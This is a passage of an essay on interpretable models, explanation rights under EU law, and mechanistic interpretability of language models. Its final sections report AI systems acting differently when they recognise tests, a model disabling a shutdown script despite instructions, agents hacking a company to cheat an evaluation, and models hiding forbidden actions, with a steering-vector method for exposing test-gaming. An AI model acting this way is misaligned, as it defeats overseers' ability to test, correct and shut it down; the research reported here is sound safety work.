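The set of models that predict about equally well tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, that is, when people with the same recorded facts have different outcomes. If two men with identical records leave jail and only one is arrested again, no model can be right about both. A complex model can fit such chance differences in its training data, but this makes it less accurate for new people. Developers then have to use simpler models, many of which do about equally well.

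The set can be tiny when a complicated rule determines every outcome without noise. Rudin and colleagues point out that anyone who tries to explain a black box faces this situation, because its outputs follow exactly from a complicated calculation. A simple model may therefore predict loan defaults as well as a black box does but be unable to reproduce its predictions.

### When readable models keep up

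In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) limits her claim mainly to noisy problems with tabular data, where each case is a row of meaningful facts such as age or income. She says many people see a trade-off because they compare modern black boxes with decision-tree software from the 1980s, which rarely finds the best trees. Her own examples support her, but other recent comparisons are mixed. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a modest advantage for a black box, and *XNNTab* (2025) found both small and very large gaps across seven datasets.

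| Data | Measure | Best black box | Conventional readable model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan records from the credit-scoring company FICO | Accuracy | 72.7% | 73.8% | Rudin and colleagues |
| Data used to compare explanation methods | AUC | 0.917 | 0.900 | *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* |
| Dataset with the smallest gap of the seven | Macro F1 | 0.716 | 0.701 | *XNNTab* |
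| Dataset with the largest gap of the seven | Macro F1 | 0.638 | 0.448 | *XNNTab* |

Macro F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that gives each category equal weight, however rare. In the last row, a decision tree would be a poor substitute for the black box. XNNTab, a neural network redesigned to be readable, scored 0.634 on the same data.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) also modifies a neural network. The modified network's predictions are weighted averages of the known outcomes of past cases, and users can see every weight. Across 55 datasets, its accuracy was within 0.2% of the original network's. But a neural network still determines which cases are similar, so users can see which past cases counted but not why.

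*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen methods for building readable models on 216 tabular datasets and found that the ones designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) adds that developers need a lot of subject expertise to build a readable model as accurate as a black box. Rudin accepts the longer training and the need for expertise when decisions are high-stakes, because she thinks a flawed model is worse than spending more of an analyst's time.

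Rudin has suggested a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who says that legislators could impose such a rule but that nobody will pay for a short list of conditions they can apply in their heads. Rudin's weaker proposal, that anyone introducing a black box must report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, would be easier to enforce, because a regulator could check such a report but could rarely be sure that no equally accurate readable model exists.

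### Images and language

A short list of rules about pixels would mean nothing to a reader. Rudin's 2025 paper also accepts that neural networks dominate image and language tasks, which have little noise (a photograph of a chair always contains a chair). For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples from the training data. Such a network might identify a sparrow by matching the bird's head and throat to those of sparrows in the training images, then adding up the similarities.

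Grote calls this moderate interpretability, in contrast to the strong interpretability of a small decision tree. He judges approaches by how well models perform on new patients and how well doctors and models make decisions together. By these standards, he finds readable designs more promising than post hoc explanations or reliance on test results alone, but he doubts that strongly interpretable models can match neural networks on medical images.

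His main example is a network that Barnett, Rudin and others built to judge whether lesions on mammograms are cancerous. Radiologists marked the relevant edges of lesions on some training images, and training penalised the network for using other parts of the picture. The network then shows which region it used and which known lesion that region resembles. This gives a doctor a comparison to disagree with, whereas a saliency map shows only where to look.

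Grote is generous in saying that the network comes close to the radiologists. Their AUC was 0.91, and the network's was about 0.07 lower. The network would therefore rate a harmless lesion as more suspicious than a cancerous one in about 16% of random pairs, compared with 9% for the radiologists. He also notes that nobody knows how the network compares with an unrestricted one, or whether it reduces diagnostic errors.

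These designs are only partly readable. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that answer a question in named steps, such as finding some items, filtering them and picking the largest number. People can follow the steps, but each one is a black box that may not do what its name suggests. Similarly, the mammogram network shows that it treats two lesions as similar, but not why.

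Readable models are even harder to build for language. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) pursues this goal, but the leading chatbots remain black boxes. Rudin and colleagues allow exceptions to their rule where building a readable model is impractical, which is currently the case for most uses of chatbots.

### Readable models that do harm

The Broward County rule lists do not mention race, but like COMPAS, they wrongly predicted new charges more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because the Black defendants in the data were younger and had longer records, averaging 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6. Rudin and colleagues found in 2018 that even a model based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. A readable list lets people see which facts produce the difference and argue about whether courts should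 use them, but it does not remove the difference.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplifying a model can turn a group's disadvantage into bias against that group. Suppose a lender's model uses income and savings, and one group has less savings on average at every income level. If the lender drops savings to simplify the model, group membership becomes a useful proxy for savings. A model that used this proxy would lower the score of everyone in the group, including people with large savings.

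A developer can partly remedy this by searching the Rashomon set for an equally accurate but fairer model. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) warns that a model picked from the set at random may discriminate much more than the least discriminatory one. However, someone still has to decide to search the set and choose a measure of fairness.

Readers also have to understand the model in front of them. In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) point out that a model may be clear only to people with technical and subject expertise. Grote cites research suggesting that people struggle to spot errors even in quite simple models.

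### The defence of post hoc explanations

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that an explanation can be useful without being completely faithful. Human experts often reconstruct their reasons after making a decision, and people trust them anyway because of their track record. Scientists also learn from models they know are simplified. An approximate explanation of a neural network might suggest that some biological mechanism is involved in a disease, which researchers could then test in experiments.

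Oh limits this defence to scientific uses and to explanation methods that do better than chance at identifying what affects a model's output, which many popular ones do not. The defence is convincing within these limits, but mainly because the experiment would expose a misleading explanation. A defendant given a wrong explanation of a risk score has no experiment to expose the error, so Oh's defence is compatible with Rudin's view of high-stakes decisions. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) likewise calls an explanation useful if it helps predict the underlying pattern in the data, which is different from describing how a particular model works.

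Madsen and colleagues give a more practical reason for post hoc methods. Many companies lack the staff to design a readable model and would rather buy a ready-made neural network. This explains why post hoc methods are common, but it doesn't make their explanations more faithful.

### Readable models and testing

People who favour readable models and people who favour testing both distrust post hoc explanations as grounds for relying on a model. Rudin, too, relies on tests to show that readable models are accurate enough. The two sides disagree about what a good test score shows. London and Durán would allow a black box if there were enough evidence that it was reliable, whereas Rudin and colleagues object that standard tests rest on the assumptions that future cases will resemble the test cases and that the data contain no faults.

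The Rashomon set makes this objection stronger. On the FICO data, one model depended most on an outside estimate of the applicant's risk, while another, similarly accurate, depended most on how much of their available credit the applicant was using. Duede warned that models with similar scores may behave differently in use. Someone who could read them might have a reason to prefer one, much as the doctors had a reason to object to the asthma rule.

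Reading a model can also improve its accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted electrical failures under New York's streets, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by interpreting the results, which revealed problems in the data that they could correct.

If a readable model and a black box do equally well, a supporter of testing loses nothing by choosing the readable one. The choice is harder when the black box scores higher. Grote would still prefer a model whose behaviour is understood and stable across hospitals to one that usually does better but can fail badly. But a readable model is not necessarily more stable, and hospitals can check which is more stable by testing both on patients from several places. If the black box kept its advantage everywhere, choosing the readable model would mean accepting more wrong diagnoses in return for a better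 chance of noticing faults that the tests had missed.

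## The view that people affected by a decision are owed an explanation

Supporters of testing and supporters of readable models mostly disagree about how to get good decisions. Some philosophers and lawyers think that institutions also owe an explanation to the people they make decisions about, even when the decisions are correct. If so, understanding is a goal in itself, and a better test record can't replace it.

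### What a refused applicant may want

Suppose Leila earns £30,000 a year, owes £9,000 and applies for a loan. The lender's black-box model estimates a 14% chance that she will default, and the lender refuses anyone above 8%. She might now want at least four things.

One is proof that the system is accurate, which testing can supply. If about 140 of every 1,000 past borrowers with a score of 14% defaulted, her score is a fair estimate for people with similar records. The lender can show this only if it has lent to such people, perhaps before it set the limit at 8%.

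The applicant may also want the reason for this decision. The test record doesn't contain it, because the record would be the same whichever of her circumstances had raised the score. The lender could change parts of her application and run the model again to find out which facts made the difference, but this wouldn't show why those facts should count against her.

If she plans to apply again, she will want to know what to change. The same runs show what would get her approved today, but not whether she could realistically make the change or whether the lender will still be using this model next year.

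Finally, she may want grounds for an appeal. If the lender recorded a debt she has already paid off, a copy of her data is enough to prove the mistake. But suppose part of her debt is a student loan, which she only has to repay when her income is high enough, and the model treats it like a credit card bill. To object, she needs to know that the model does this and why the lender thinks it is appropriate, and she can't learn either from the model's overall accuracy.

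Testing on past cases therefore deals with accuracy, and running the model on altered applications helps with the rest. But someone at the lender still has to state and defend its rules.

### Counterfactual explanations

The altered applications are the basis of counterfactual explanations, which state what change to the facts would have reversed a decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them for automated decisions. The lender might get these results for Leila:

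| Application submitted to the model | Estimated chance of default | Decision | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: income £30,000, debts £9,000 | 14% | Refuse | 0 |
| Income £40,000 | 10% | Refuse | 1.0 |
| Income £45,000 | 8% | Approve | 1.5 |
| Debts £3,000 | 8% | Approve | 1.2 |
| Income £37,500 and debts £6,000 | 8% | Approve | 1.35 |

Several changes would reverse the decision, so the lender needs a way to choose between them. A common choice is the smallest change, measured by

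d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / sₖ

Here x is the original application, x′ is the altered one, and sₖ is how much applicants typically differ in fact k. Dividing by sₖ allows comparison between facts in different units, such as pounds and years of employment. The table is based on assumed typical differences of £10,000 in income and £5,000 in debts. Cutting her debts by £6,000 is a change of 6,000 / 5,000 = 1.2, the smallest in the table that gets her approved. The lender can tell her that it refused her because she owes £9,000, and that it would have approved her if she had owed £3,000.

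Anyone who can run the model can produce or check this statement without knowing how the model works, because it only describes the model's outputs for two applications. The lender can also give Leila the explanation without publishing the model.

Which explanation she gets depends heavily on the scale, though. If incomes typically differed by £15,000 instead of £10,000, raising her income to £45,000 would be a change of only 1.0, and the lender would tell her to earn more instead of owing less. Both statements are true, but they would lead her to make different plans. She also couldn't learn from either one whether the lender is right to count her student loan.

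### Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation

In 2009 Washington, D.C. began using IMPACT, a complex and secret model for evaluating teachers, to help decide whom to fire. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) reports that teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. One teacher, Sarah Bax, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

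Vredenburgh compares such cases with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the police arrest a man without telling him the charge. He can't prove his innocence, and he couldn't have avoided arrest by behaving differently, because he doesn't know the rules. In her terms he lacks "informed self-advocacy", which combines three abilities:

- Representation: having a say in what the rules are.
- Agency: planning one's conduct around the rules.
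- Accountability: getting mistakes and unfair decisions corrected.

Vredenburgh argues for a right to explanation using the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat. It must also do this better than the alternatives would, without imposing burdens that anyone could reasonably reject. She applies the argument only to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including courts, welfare offices, and private institutions that control important goods such as credit.

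She wants the institution to state its rule and the main reasons for it, for the sake of representation and accountability. For the sake of agency, she wants it to state the rule and general facts about what causes the outcome it cares about. Leila would then learn how the lender weighs debts against income and why, and what generally helps people repay their loans. She does not ask for an account of the decision-maker's motives or the model's internals.

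Someone who follows a counterfactual explanation may look like a better borrower without becoming one. Acting on the causes of repayment does make her a better borrower, but the model may not give her a better result. Vredenburgh wants people to know the decision rule as well as these causes, partly because a lender may favour one way of becoming a good borrower over another.

#### Whether evidence would be enough

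Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and each employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that evidence. No employer had explained its decision, so evidence of unfairness might seem to be enough without an explanation.

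Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer and would not have filed a complaint. An applicant who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer treats credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the link between the two is doubtful. She needs to know the employer's reasons to see what is wrong with them.

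This is a good argument that someone has to obtain the reasons, but that person need not be the applicant. A regulator could demand them from employers and act for everyone who took the test. Vredenburgh herself wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates, because people have other things to do than study bureaucracies. She cites Indiana, which automated its welfare decisions. People received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing.

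Agency is harder to delegate. A regulator can correct an unfair refusal for Leila, but she can't plan around a rule that only the regulator knows. Vredenburgh's argument is therefore strongest where people need to know a rule in advance to comply with it, as they do when an institution punishes people for breaking it.

#### Rules simple enough to contest

Her best example of accountability is a program that the Australian government used to detect overpaid welfare benefits. The program divided a person's yearly income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of seasonal work and claimed benefits during the other six. The program would assign them A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, and might then issue a demand for repayment of benefits they were entitled to. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people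 could correct such mistakes without learning any details of how the program had handled their case.

Officials could have found this fault by testing the program against people's payslips. But the people who received the demands already had their payslips, so an explanation of the rule let them use information the government had not checked. Explaining decisions to those affected therefore has an advantage even for someone who cares only about accuracy.

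The Australian rule was simple, however, and publishing a neural network's weights would not have helped anybody in the same way. Vredenburgh suggests giving people a simpler set of rules that approximates the network. Rudin's objection to imperfect approximations applies here, and Vredenburgh agrees that false explanations are useless or harmful.

Her answer depends on what is at stake. If an institution imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, she would forbid an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to learn how to comply. If it distributes benefits such as jobs, she would allow more abstract explanations, provided that everyone is about equally able to use them. She would require no explanation when the stakes are low. Her position is stricter than a duty to inform people, because it would prevent some uses of black boxes altogether.

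Seth Lazar makes a related argument about the power to govern. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, Lazar thinks people must be able to know about this power and challenge it, and that opaque computer systems could make this impossible. On this view, the whole public is owed explanations, including people a model has never turned down.

### What European law requires

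Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to avoid fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

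Article 15 lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Neither article uses the word "explanation", which appears in recital 71, part of the introductory text. Whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation was therefore open to dispute.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score, but that score showed very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet added nothing, and the dispute over enforcement reached the CJEU.

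An expert for the Vienna court that referred the case had listed what the company should disclose. The list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and other people's scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the calculation.

The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough on its own, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The company can't avoid this duty by pointing out that the calculation is complicated.

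The judges added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, so a company with a black box may be able to comply. But the CJEU also said that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view and contest the decision. As Leila's student loan shows, a counterfactual may not give people the reason they need to do that, and the judges didn't say what should happen in that case.

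Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled out blanket rules like Austria's, which had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The procedure also lets an authority with access to the real calculation check whether an explanation matches it, which CK could not have done herself.

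Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might try to avoid it by buying scores from another company and making the final decision itself. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling, *SCHUFA*, that limits this workaround. The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

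#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives people a broader right. It covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, except systems under point 2. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can apply where a loan officer makes the final decision.

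The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is less clear when anyone will be able to use it. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law available on EUR-Lex, changed several other dates shortly before that day, but not the date for Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* also says that obligations the amendments don't address keep their original dates.

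However, the amendments postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on that classification, so people probably can't rely on the article before then. High-risk systems already in use by that date are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that keeps an old model unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, in which case its applicants would have to rely on the GDPR.

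### Objections to a right to explanation

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases, or to most kinds of explanation. According to the summary in MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, they hold that explanations are sometimes useful, but that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

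An institution might instead owe people a justification of its rules and a human review of its decisions. Leila's lender could publish its policy on debts, with evidence that people who owe more default more often, and have a loan officer decide her case from scratch. The model's reasons would then no longer matter, just as an examiner who re-marks a paper doesn't need to know why the first examiner gave it a low mark.

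This would satisfy many people, and it is close to Vredenburgh's proposal, which already asks for the rule and the reasons for it. But it works only if the officer considers the case afresh. An officer who looks at the 14% and confirms the refusal has added nothing, and Leila can't easily change the officer's mind if she doesn't know what counted against her. Vredenburgh makes the corresponding point that an explanation can't overturn a decision unless there is a way to appeal.

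Institutions can also use explanations to placate people. Suppose the model would have approved Leila with the same income and debts if she had lived in a different postcode. If the lender told her only about her debts, the explanation would be true and might satisfy her, but she would not learn the fact she had most reason to challenge. Vredenburgh recognises a similar danger, that a simplified account of a complex system may give people an illusion of understanding. A regulator with access to the model could guard against this by submitting altered applications and checking whether the lender's explanation left out any change that would have reversed the decision.

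Another objection is that people often can't explain their own decisions either, which Zerilli and colleagues used to question the standards applied to machines. This is a problem for anyone who demands the true causes of every decision, but less so for Vredenburgh, because an official who doesn't know whether tiredness influenced a decision can still state the rule and argue that the decision follows from it. She applies her argument to human bureaucracies as well as algorithms.

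On Vredenburgh's view, however, a justification needn't describe how the decision was made, so a lender can offer a respectable rule that fits a refusal even if the model's output depended on something else. She relies partly on statistics to catch this. American regulators, for example, treat a hiring procedure as suspect if it selects a protected group at less than about four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hired 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, it would have to justify its procedure. The CJEU's standard is more demanding because it requires the company to explain the principles it actually applied.

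Vredenburgh's argument is convincing for decisions that people must be able to plan around or challenge, but it supports a duty to state and defend rules more than a duty to reveal how a model works. Testing is still needed to check that the stated rules match what the model does.

### Understanding as an aim of science

Many philosophers of science similarly argue that research misses part of its aim if it produces accurate predictions without understanding. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but doesn't explain how the chain of amino acids folds into that shape. Someone who understood the folding process could work out what would happen under untested conditions, such as an unusual temperature. Many scientists would also want to know how proteins fold even if the knowledge had no use.

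An opaque model can still help people understand the things it makes predictions about. A biologist who knows the shapes of two proteins may be able to explain why a drug binds to one and not the other, without knowing how AlphaFold predicted the shapes. Scientists need experiments or models of the physical process to explain how proteins fold, and a more accurate AlphaFold would not replace those methods.

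## What interpretability is for in large language models

A lender knows what its model should predict and can later check which borrowers repaid. Chatbot developers have a harder problem, because people use the same model to draft letters, ask about symptoms, write software and carry out long jobs on a computer, and nobody can list every situation in which they will use it. The large language models behind chatbots learn to predict text from an enormous number of examples, and further training shapes how they respond to requests, but nobody designs the internal procedures they learn.

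Some AI safety researchers worry that a model could pick up aims its developers didn't intend and hide them. Many of them work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to understand a neural network from its internal components and activity. Some hope to understand models well enough to find any hidden aim, while others would settle for partial knowledge that helps with a safety problem they can measure. Critics think the field has been studying networks at the wrong level.

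### Inspecting a model for hidden aims

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues for full understanding of models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares training a model to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, the light and the trellis, but can't predict the plant's exact shape. Developers likewise control the conditions of training but not the structure that results, so they can't rule out harmful behaviour by checking their design.

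Amodei wants a "brain scan" for models that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem with further training and scan it again, as a doctor orders an MRI before and after prescribing a drug. He thinks a model's behaviour is unreliable evidence when the suspected fault is deceit. He compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since the answer may be informative but a terrorist would probably also say no.

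When Amodei wrote this, in April 2025, he knew of no solid evidence that models had deceived people or sought power in real-world conditions. Lindsey (2026) has since reported, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's model Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. It is unclear from such incidents whether a model was pursuing an aim of its own, had misunderstood its instructions, or was doing what its training had rewarded, and each case may need a different remedy.

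Amodei expects other benefits from interpretability. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse, and developers currently discover them only by trying them. If developers could see what a model knows, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically. Interpretability could also let lenders use models for mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain. These are mostly reasons to want interpretability as a means, which is consistent with Krishnan's argument. But Amodei also writes that people deserve to understand their creations before those creations transform their lives, which comes closer to valuing understanding for its own sake.

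He was willing to bet strongly that a reliable scan would exist within five to ten years, but he thought AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He did not want governments to require scans yet, because the method was too immature for anyone to know what a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

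He also conceded that a gap remained between finding concepts inside a model and reducing any of these risks. The main practical evidence in his essay was an experiment in which several teams, some of them using interpretability tools, found a fault that colleagues had planted in a model.

### Models that recognise tests

The pneumonia network gave the same prediction for a given set of findings whether a researcher was testing it or a doctor was using it. A language model's input can contain clues that it is in a test, such as the name of a company that doesn't exist. If the model has learned to respond to these clues, it may behave better in tests than in use. Running more tests of the same kind would not fix this, because they would contain the same clues.

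*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

A team led by Jack Lindsey then intervened inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The team looked for a pattern in these numbers that went with recognising a test. The method that worked best was simple:

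1. Take two prompts that contrast in whether the model seems to be in a test.
2. Subtract the activations for one from the activations for the other, which gives a list of differences, v, called a steering vector.
3. While the model works through the alignment tests, subtract a multiple of v from its activations: a′ = a − c·v.

With test recognition partly suppressed in this way, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

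This is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, but 8% is not the rate that ordinary users would see, because the tests were not a random sample of real use and the intervention may have changed more than test recognition. Nanda and colleagues call this second problem a core difficulty, because the interference itself might make a model behave worse. Researchers can check for this by subtracting other vectors of the same length. If the model still behaves well, the interference alone is an unlikely explanation.

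Lindsey's team did all this with what Nanda and colleagues describe as a highly incomplete understanding of the model. The team could read and change its internal activity but could not say in any detail how the model reached its decisions. Shen's ladder of access has no level between running a model without seeing how it works and understanding it. The Sonnet study suggests that access to a model's internals can be useful well before anyone understands them.

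### Sparse autoencoders and probes

A full account of a model has to describe it in parts that people can recognise. Researchers found some such parts in early image networks, where one neuron (a unit of the network) detected cars partly from the activity of wheel-detecting neurons in an earlier layer. But according to Amodei, most neurons in language models seemed to respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

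The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept a pattern across several of them. In this invented example, two neurons represent three concepts:

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Music | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 changes with all three concepts, so it is hard to interpret on its own. The two values together still identify the concept, as long as the text is about only one of the three. A network can therefore represent a great many concepts if few of them occur at the same time.

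A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a typical version, training adjusts W, b, V and c to make the following total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

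The first part measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The second part is a penalty for using features, scaled by λ, so the autoencoder has to represent each set of activations with only a few. If it worked perfectly on the example above, dogs, taxes and music would each get their own feature. Researchers or an AI model then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature.

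Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitating. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers can change a feature to test whether it affects the output. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers have also traced how features combine. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin.

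A probe answers a narrower question. To detect harmful requests, for instance, a researcher collects examples of harmful and harmless ones, records the model's activations for each, and fits a formula such as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here p is the estimated probability that a request is harmful, and w gives each activation a weight. This is logistic regression, the readable method that the pneumonia team chose, applied to activations instead of a patient's findings. A probe takes little compute to train and run, but the researcher has to know what to look for and have labelled examples of it.

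Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team expected a classifier built from a few recognisable features to work better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe, which might rely on accidental patterns in its training examples. Nanda and colleagues report that this expectation was largely wrong. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, report that sparse autoencoders also did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. One likely reason is that an autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and a classifier that relies on its features can't use the information that is lost. In March 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority.

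The team also concluded that it had been measuring the wrong thing. It had tried to reduce the autoencoders' reconstruction error for a given number of active features, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful.

Nanda and colleagues still recommend sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for. Researchers have used them to show, for example, that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing. They could have found this with a probe only if they had already suspected it. Sparse autoencoders therefore have a use that a better-scoring probe does not replace, which matters for the older argument that explanations can reveal unimagined faults. When researchers can already state their question, Nanda and colleagues advise building a labelled dataset instead.

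### Judging interpretability by its uses

The DeepMind team then applied this lesson to all of its work. Nanda and colleagues now advise researchers to start with a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. Researchers should then choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for the goal, such as suppressing test recognition in one current model. They should try the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, and using probes and steering vectors. They should develop more complex methods only if these fail.

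A proxy task is good if success on it would convince researchers that they had made progress towards the real goal. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do well on a badly chosen test but miss strategic deception.

The team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim for several reasons. Models now show enough worrying behaviour for researchers to study it directly. They also use outside tools and work through long sequences of partly random steps, which makes a complete account harder. Networks can compensate when researchers disable a component, so disabling it may not reveal what it normally does. Sparse autoencoders also still have a large reconstruction error that shows no sign of disappearing. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead. In its milder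 published position, the team calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not want everyone to stop working on it.

An investigation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how the advice works in practice. While solving maths problems, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after instructions to allow the shutdown. The team read its written reasoning, which suggested it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and comply. When they changed the instructions to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They stopped there, without examining the model's activations.

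The change in behaviour is good evidence that conflicting instructions were the cause. But the team got its hypothesis from the model's written reasoning, and this method will work less well on models that write down less of their reasoning.

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objected that people can seldom foresee the uses of basic research. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. If they had considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years, they might never have begun. The critic also worried that safety researchers were losing the ambition to understand intelligence at all.

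Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that people can reduce a risk substantially without a deep theory. Nanda and colleagues accept that the most important insights may come from undirected work, and want some of the field to do it. But they think too many researchers already choose it because it is the work they most enjoy. They advise exploring for about two weeks and then deciding deliberately whether to continue.

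Newton and Darwin are also examples chosen with hindsight, and many curious people have spent years on ideas that led nowhere. Still, the DeepMind team's favourite example, the Sonnet 4.5 study, fits poorly with its own advice. Lindsey's team, which did the study, usually explores a puzzling behaviour freely and finds measurable tasks useful mainly as a final check. Nanda and colleagues call Lindsey's team unusually successful at this, but they don't expect most researchers to have the strengths that make it work.

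A forum post, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, makes the opposite complaint about measured tasks. It argues that if interpretability tools have to beat simpler black-box methods on a task, researchers will keep whatever raises the score, even if it teaches nobody how the model works. The DeepMind team answers that a task can measure understanding. For example, researchers who think they know why a model acts deceptively can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop it, and test it. This answers the objection only if researchers choose such tasks, and a team under pressure to improve a monitor may not.

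### Studying parts or larger patterns

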